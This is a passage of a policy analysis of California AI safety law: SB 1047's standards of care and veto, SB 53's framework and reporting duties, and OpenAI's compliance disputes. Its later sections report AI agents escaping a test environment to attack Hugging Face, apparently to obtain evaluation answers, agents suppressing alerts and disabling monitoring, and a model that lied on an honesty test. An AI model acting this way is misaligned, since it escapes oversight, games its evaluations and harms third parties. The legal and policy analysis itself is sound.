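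| Testing | Specific tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model poses no such risk | A testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether it does |
| Safeguards | "Reasonable safeguards" to prevent a critical harm | "Reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | No release if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one |

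The release ban in the last row did not depend on "reasonable assurance" or "reasonable care." Read literally, it applied even to a developer that had taken every sensible precaution, if its model still posed an unreasonable risk. A court would probably have judged that risk by what the developer could have known at the time, which would have brought the ban closer to a reasonable care standard. Even so, the amendments loosened the bill less than the change in wording suggests.

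The August 15 amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed what replaced it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The existing Government Operations Agency would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors, under a board that grew from five members to nine. The agency would not take over the Division's job of reviewing developers' certificates every year. Developers would instead publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, and the attorney general could ask for the full versions.

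The final bill replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance" and removed the penalty of perjury. A developer that lied in a statement would face only the existing law on filing false documents with a public agency. The signing officer still had to describe what he or she had read and how the company had checked its compliance.

The June text required a private auditor's certificate before a model's release. The final bill replaced this with a yearly audit. The audits were to begin in 2026, two years earlier than the certificates, but a company could release a model months before receiving the auditor's report.

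The final bill still let the attorney general seek an injunction before a disaster, although reports of the amendments often suggested that the attorney general could no longer act that early. Under the June version, the attorney general could seek fines for a violation that had hurt nobody, but could get an injunction or a shutdown order only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill reversed these conditions, requiring harm or an imminent risk for fines but not for injunctions. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that a court could, for example, order a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before it continued distributing a model. Calvin described the bar for such an order as high, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

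The attorney general could have used that power only if redacted documents, the 72-hour incident reports or a whistleblower revealed the danger in time. A company that misdescribed its tests or broke its own protocol, without hurting or imminently endangering anyone, would have risked a court order but no fine under the bill's main penalty clause. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that civil penalties would replace criminal ones for false statements. Under the final text, those civil penalties also mostly depended on harm or an imminent risk.

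### Assurance, from auditing and nuclear licensing

An auditor can't check every invoice at a large company, so he or she samples transactions, confirms balances with banks and tests the company's controls until the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. International auditing standards define this as a "high, but not absolute" level of assurance. Under the same standards, difficulty or expense alone doesn't justify skipping a check that has no substitute. If the auditor can't get the evidence, the company doesn't get a clean opinion, regardless of how hard everyone tried.

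Nuclear licensing works in a similar way. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor to operate, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may do so when deciding whether to demand safety beyond that level.

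In auditing, an outside auditor gives reasonable assurance, and in nuclear regulation a federal commission does. SB 1047 borrowed the phrase for a system in which developers would give the assurance about their own models. AI developers also have much less evidence to rely on than auditors and nuclear engineers, who have decades of records on how accounts go wrong and how pumps fail.

Opponents made the reasonable assurance standard sound stricter than it was. Researchers at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to show that no use of a model would cause a catastrophe, but the bill never required this. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that such misreadings probably contributed to the standard's removal from the bill.

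### Care, from negligence law

Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence cases. Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that it does not require anyone to prove a model safe. A court considers what harm the defendant could have foreseen, what others in the same position do, and how much a further precaution would have cost.

The best-known statement of the cost test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case of 1947. A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

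B < P × L.

If a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, P is the size of that reduction. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and judges usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Still, the formula explains much of what courts and juries decide. It would easily have required the cheap change to the key that General Motors rejected.

A company that has worked hard and still doesn't know enough about its model may have taken reasonable care without being able to give reasonable assurance. In the earlier example, testers got past the model's refusals once in a week of trying. Suppose the company closes that gap, tests for another week and finds nothing. If its rivals do no more than this and no cheap further test exists, the company has probably taken reasonable care. But two weeks of testing may well not justify high confidence that criminals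 won't find another way in. A developer can therefore cite the weakness of current tests to help show that it took reasonable care, but that weakness also makes reasonable assurance harder to give.

### A safeguard that costs more than it saves

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 3% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A monitoring system that costs $20 million would cut the chance to 1.5%.

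The safeguard would reduce the expected damage from $30 million (3% of $1 billion) to $15 million. Since it would cost $20 million, on a pure cost comparison the company is not negligent if it releases the model without the safeguard, and the victims bear the loss if the disaster happens.

Under the June wording, the company would also need reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk. If a court thought a 3% chance of a billion-dollar disaster unreasonable, the company would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model, regardless of the safeguard's price. Buying the safeguard might not be enough, since the remaining 1.5% chance could also be too high. If the court instead decided what was "unreasonable" by weighing costs and benefits, the two standards would give much the same answer. The bill didn't settle which reading was right, and the final release ban kept the words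 "unreasonable risk", so the dispute would have remained if the bill had become law.

The example is artificial in several ways, and most of them favor buying the safeguard:

- It counts only money. With another $333 million of harm the safeguard would break even. If each death counts as $13 million, roughly the value that federal agencies use, 26 deaths would be enough.
- The safeguard may protect later models too. If two equally risky models share the $20 million, each pays $10 million to save $15 million.
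- Companies release models repeatedly. Ten releases that each carry an independent 3% risk have about a 26% chance of at least one disaster. At 1.5% the chance is about 14%.
- The choice is seldom between this safeguard and nothing. The company could delay for a month, or start with a few trusted customers, and a plaintiff could argue that either would have been cheap.

It also leaves out the benefits of releasing the model, which could justify some risk. The 3% is the least realistic part, because nobody can currently measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe anywhere near that precisely. A company that estimates 1% when its critics estimate 10% could do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer because its estimate was wrong.

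### Who judges, and with what hindsight

The reactor's owner must convince the commission before the plant starts up, and doubts delay the license. Under a negligence standard, the developer alone decides whether it has taken reasonable care before release, and a jury may review that decision years later. The jurors are supposed to ask what a reasonable developer would have done with the knowledge available at release, even though they already know about the disaster.

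That knowledge is hard to set aside. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter thought it should. Among others who were given the same information but also told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not having paid. A developer that expects jurors to reason this way might take more care than the formula requires, or it might avoid writing down its doubts so that a jury can't read them.

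The June version of SB 1047 combined the two systems awkwardly, because the developer would decide whether its own assurance was reasonable and a court might review that decision much later. The final bill's standard, reasonable care, was at least one that courts apply all the time. But they apply it best after an accident, when they can examine a specific thing the defendant failed to do. A judge asked for an injunction before any harm would have had to predict the danger from the same poor tests as the developer.

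### Custom and a company's own rules

The final bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed that protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

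The third would let a developer defend itself by pointing to its rivals' practices. In ordinary negligence law, that defense helps but doesn't decide the case. In his opinion in the 1932 tugboat case, Hand warned that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The main exception is medicine, where courts have traditionally let the profession's own customs set the standard. AI developers have no such exception, and SB 1047 would not have created one.

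Custom is a weak guide in an industry with so few companies. If three companies test for two weeks because each is afraid of losing ground to the other two, a court would learn more from their practice about competition than about safety. Comparing companies could still raise standards, since one company that adopts a better protocol makes the others look worse. But like the test of foreseeable risks in the first drafts, the comparison would be least useful for judging the company with the most capable model. The bill partly addressed these limits by requiring developers to consider guidance from NIST, the federal AI Safety Institute and other reputable bodies, though it did not require them to follow it.

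Under the second factor, a company's own protocol could be used as evidence against it. California courts already allow something similar. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the state's supreme court held that a jury may treat an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. Courts in some other states, such as Virginia, have excluded such private rules, partly because a company that sets itself high standards shouldn't be worse off than one that sets none. SB 1047 dealt with that worry fairly well, because a developer with a vague protocol would have little to violate but would do badly on the quality of the protocol and on the comparison with its peers.

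### Who wanted what

In July, Anthropic wrote to the Legislature that the state should hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety practices in advance, and that the quality of a developer's safety plan should help to show whether it had taken reasonable care. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* relayed a TechCrunch report that many of the August changes followed Anthropic's suggestions, though the Legislature did not adopt all of them. For example, the amended bill still allowed injunctions before harm occurred. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

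OpenAI opposed the bill after the amendments too. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter that Congress should regulate frontier models, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Senator Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize any provision of the bill. Kwon objected to California regulating frontier models at all, so changing the standard of care would not have resolved his objection.

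Wiener and the sponsors saw familiarity as an advantage of reasonable care. Calvin called it the most common standard in tort law and a better fit for models that can behave in ways nobody foresees. But if developers already owed this duty, the bill's central requirement added little. The bill would still have added a written protocol, preserved test results, audits, whistleblower protections and a public official who could sue.

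Legal scholars disagreed about whether ordinary negligence was enough. Shortly before the August amendments, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard and three prominent computer scientists signed a letter that called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability instead. In his view, negligence courts look for a specific precaution that the defendant failed to take, and will seldom ask whether it was reasonable to build or release the system at all. For example, a developer that justifiably leaves out the $20 million safeguard pays nothing for the 3% risk it imposes on everyone else. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the damage but could choose its own precautions.

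Developers of open-weight models were still more concerned about responsibility for other people's modifications than about whether the bill required reasonable assurance or reasonable care. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, argued that this responsibility would discourage open releases. The August amendments partly addressed this concern. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) would have no duties as a developer. The original developer would not be responsible for a harm if its model had made no material difference, for instance because the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

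The final text's definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Removing the safeguards from an open model costs far less, so the copies most likely to be dangerous seem to have fallen outside the definition. This was probably a drafting mistake, because the protocol still had to describe how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications.

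### What a violation would have cost

The final bill kept the caps on fines at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but applied them to a smaller base, the cost at average cloud prices of the computing power used to train the model. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum first fine would have been a little more than $10 million.

That fine is half the price of the safeguard in the example, so even a developer certain of being caught would have saved money by paying it. The formula tied the fine to what a company had spent on computing, which may have little to do with the harm its model could cause. Better algorithms would lower the fine as well as the cost of training.

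Most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages. The attorney general could also seek these, including punitive damages for malice, fraud or oppression. The bill preserved victims' rights under other laws. It voided contracts in which a developer shifted its liability to customers, and it let courts disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid paying. A developer could still have owed more than it was able to pay.

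### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any framework should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

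The first point is a fair criticism of computing thresholds, but it is a better argument for a broader law than for no law, and the bill let the state revise the threshold starting in 2027. The second point seems weaker for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a general-purpose model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quoted Wiener's complaint that the veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

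Newsom did not object to the reasonable care standard, the fines or letting developers assess their own models. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He appointed a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop workable rules.

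### Negligence without the bill

The veto left the duty of care to the courts, which have so far applied it more to harm chatbots may cause individual users than to catastrophes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including negligence and defective design. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its answers. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required.

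A case like *Garcia* has one known victim and a record of his conversations, but after a cyberattack on a power grid, the plaintiffs might not be able to show which model the attackers had used. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make such harms traceable to their models, a duty that ordinary negligence law does not clearly impose. In 2025, California barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it.

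## California's SB 53 and the duty to follow one's own rules

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them, but it sets no minimum level of safety for their models. A company that breaks a strict promise can therefore face a penalty for conduct that would be lawful for a company that never made the promise.

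The bill grew out of a report that Newsom's group of experts published in June 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the group argued that AI developers should disclose what they know about their models' risks, citing the example of the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer.

### Which companies and risks the law covers

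SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little would have few duties, and it couldn't be fined for neglecting them because the penalty section covers only large developers.

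Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
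- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap in the definition. It would probably exclude an attack on a power grid that a criminal directed step by step, using a model as a tool, however much damage it did. The first draft of SB 1047 covered such attacks.

### What a developer has to do

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. The developer has to explain, for example, how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. It also has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and precautions before deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally.

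The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no standards for any of this and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluators by saying it rarely uses any. It can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

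A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet the reporting requirement with a system card, the technical report that most developers already publish with a new model. Nobody has to sign the report, and it doesn't have to conclude that the model is safe enough to release.

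Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if they cause harm. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft itself. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is harmed, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering the reporting duty, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

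A company may use a model internally for months before any transparency report is due. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Both the summaries and the incident reports are confidential. The office will give the Legislature an anonymized account of incidents each year, starting in 2027.

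SB 53 provides for no auditors or inspectors, so the state depends heavily on employees to reveal violations. If employees who work on critical safety risks tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation. Employees in other jobs have only the protection of California's general whistleblower law.

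### Four ways to break the law

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty section, which covers four acts. The examples below use the release described earlier, in which testers got past a model's refusals once in a week of trying.

| Punishable act | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing or sending a required document | The company releases the model on Monday and posts its transparency report on Thursday | The report may consist of summaries, and the company may redact trade secrets and security details |
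| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | The company reports that nobody got past the refusals | The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Not reporting a critical safety incident | The company loses control of the model, someone is injured, and the company stays silent for a month | Few incidents count |
| Not following its own framework | Outside experts get three days with the model instead of the two weeks the company promised | The company decides what to promise |

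The good-faith exception in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* applies only to statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework might avoid a penalty for misdescribing its compliance but still face one for breaking the framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Victims, rivals and watchdog groups can't, although an employee can sue over retaliation. SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene before anyone was hurt.

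### How the bill shrank

An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The Legislature cut the penalty by nine-tenths and dropped the audits to address the concerns of opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also:

- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
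- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm;
- added the good-faith exception;
- made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it. The loss of the audits probably matters more than the smaller penalty, because the attorney general can't penalize a violation that nobody discovers.

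### What a $1 million penalty can deter

$1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, just under the threshold for counting as large, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in a newsletter from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

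Suppose that a new model earns $10 million a day, and that its developer sees a 20% chance of paying the maximum penalty if it breaks its framework. The expected cost of breaking it is

0.2 × $1 million = $200,000.

The model earns about $417,000 an hour, so the expected penalty equals about half an hour of earnings. Under the earlier $10 million cap, it would have equaled nearly five hours.

Whether the penalty deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Posting a transparency report on time costs almost nothing, so an expected penalty of $200,000 is a good reason to do it. But giving outside experts their full two weeks instead of three days would delay the release by 11 days, and the model would have earned $110 million in that time. Most of that revenue might arrive later, but if the company permanently lost even 1% of it, or $1.1 million, the delay would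 still cost over five times the expected penalty. SB 53's fines are therefore probably large enough to make companies file documents but too small to make them delay a release.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result. The company's gain from an early release is its profit, which is smaller than the revenue used here. One release may also involve several violations, and the law doesn't specify how to count them. If a court treated each day as a new violation, the expected cost would be $200,000 a day, or 2% of the model's earnings. A company caught breaking its own safety rules could also lose customers and staff, which may matter more to it than the fine.

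Other lawsuits could also cost much more, because SB 53 leaves negligence and other existing claims intact. The European Union ties its maximum fines to a developer's worldwide turnover.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law faced its first public test within six weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing severe risks. A model is rated high in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

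OpenAI gave the model the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one, which simulates attacks on entire networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Real networks are messier and better defended, so these results didn't prove the capability.

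The framework requires safeguards against misuse by outsiders for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI described many, including automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. The framework also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and one that is also skilled at hacking might disable the systems meant to contain it. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards and therefore violated SB 53.

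OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous". It explained in a note in the system card that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

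The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risks of a High model, but the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. Another passage also supports the Midas Project's position. The framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made the argument in a formal safeguards report instead of treating it as a reason to skip one.

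A third passage in the framework, under the heading of long-range autonomy, is harder to interpret. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any of the main risk categories. Read literally, this would have applied to several earlier OpenAI models, which the company already treated as High in biology. OpenAI may always have assumed that the requirement depended on autonomy, in which case its explanation was sincere and the passage was poorly drafted.

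OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also weak. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson said internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

Other evidence in the same document is mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, but the model completed none of the complex, multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI treated the model as a High hacking risk because it couldn't rule out that level of risk, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, which it was less able to measure.

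Without the autonomy condition, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it had followed its framework. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. The company conceded that this would not have been enough for a safeguards report on internal use.

Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was general counsel of Encode, an SB 53 sponsor, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, also quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident" that it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

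A court would have had to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 gives no guidance on resolving ambiguities. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework is not a contract. If judges accepted a developer's explanation whenever it was plausible, a company could escape its promises by wording them ambiguously. The framework's text seems to support The Midas Project's complaint better than OpenAI's reading, though OpenAI's reading is not absurd.

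### What happened next

The attorney general had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex by late July, when the Hugging Face break-in revived the argument. The models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". The models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the break-in doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February.

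OpenAI had learned by then that its tests could miss problems in models that work for long periods. On July 20, it disclosed that one such model had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use and that existing evaluations had not caught this. The company paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before letting staff use the model again. This was also a different model, but the evaluations' failure makes the proxy tests of February look like a weak basis for skipping a safeguard.

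The break-in also led to a dispute about wording. Several experts thought that the models had reached Critical, the level above High. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but pointed out that one part of the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", so OpenAI could argue that the models had not reached Critical. In August the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

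### Whether the law rewards weak promises

If a company can be fined only for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. SB 1047 would have let a court consider the quality of a developer's protocol and compare it with its rivals' protocols, but SB 53 has no such provision.

A company that sets a precise limit on its models' dishonesty is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promises only "appropriate" levels of honesty. In August 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the AI company xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. The watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed the violation in xAI's own documents, and The Information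 reported it.

Google's framework uses looser language, committing the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to the older model's. It later said it had run additional tests, Gallagher wrote. A prosecutor would have to prove that the improvement was "material". That seems likely here, but it would be harder to prove for a smaller gain.

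The clearest evidence for the objection is that two leading developers now have separate documents for complying with the law. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, while its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them.

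OpenAI has done something similar. By May 2026 it had published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The document defines its top two tiers of hacking ability in almost the same words as the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, but the required responses are missing:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
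|---|---|---|
| Model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Specified safeguards, including some against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" mitigations that bring risk to an acceptable level |
| Model that can attack many well-defended systems on its own | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same general commitment |

The new framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels and requires it to document why it accepts the risks that remain, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The Midas Project could hardly have brought its February complaint under this document, because it would have had no specific safeguard to cite.

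SB 53 may not be the only cause. OpenAI wrote its document to satisfy European rules as well, and a company may reasonably want one summary for several governments. Competition also weakened promises the law did not cover. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

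Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design Anthropic's policy, gave a different reason for the change. He wrote that the old rules had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Strict promises therefore have a problem too. If a company must take an expensive precaution once its model reaches a threshold, it has a reason to decide that the model hasn't reached it, much as the exemption in SB 1047 rewarded developers for finding no dangerous capabilities.

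The voluntary documents may still have some legal force. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the ban covers more than the framework the company chose for compliance. If OpenAI publicly claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it was not, the attorney general could argue that the statement itself broke the law. The good-faith exception would protect an honest and reasonable mistake, and a company could avoid the issue by admitting it had departed from its policy.

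Defenders of the law doubt that legislators could have written better rules. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whose argument Gallagher summarizes, considers the lack of prescribed standards a strength because the technology is changing too fast for officials to define good ones. That is a reasonable argument against fixing technical tests in a statute, but a less convincing one for letting each company choose its own, since a law could require a framework to state a definite response to each level of danger without dictating the response.

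Gallagher proposes a middle course modeled on accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the board. She thinks audits alone would not be enough because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, which was easy to follow. OpenAI was also asking California to toughen the law by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's annual review doesn't address how easy a framework can be to follow, because the recommendations that the state's Department of Technology must first make by January 1, 2027 concern which models and developers the law should cover, not what a framework must promise.

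## California's suit against OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and similar incidents. His complaint relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, both decades older than SB 53.

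### The attack and the limits of release rules

OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Nolan reported that two models took part, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 hostile actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI later concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the evaluation. It says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days afterward.

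Rules about release would not have prevented the break-in. Somebody has to test a model before anyone can decide whether it is safe enough to release, and a company awaiting approval could have run the same evaluation in the same flawed environment. Approval would have helped only if the process started before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Most duties in the first draft of SB 1047 would also have started that early.

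### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The Next Web cites Politico for the same conclusion. Most types of incident are reportable only if they cause harm, and nobody has reported any injuries or damage on the scale the law covers.

The category for models that deceive their developer comes closer to covering the episode. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just finding a way out, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

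A later disclosure may fit that category better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### Whether OpenAI's own rules required it to stop

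Critics thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt. The disputed phrase about flaws "of all severity levels" appears in only one of two alternative definitions of Critical. Under the other, Nolan explains, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

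That alternative seems to fit the attack better. The agents had the general goal of doing well on the evaluation, and they apparently chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was not new enough or that the target was not defended well enough. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached Critical.

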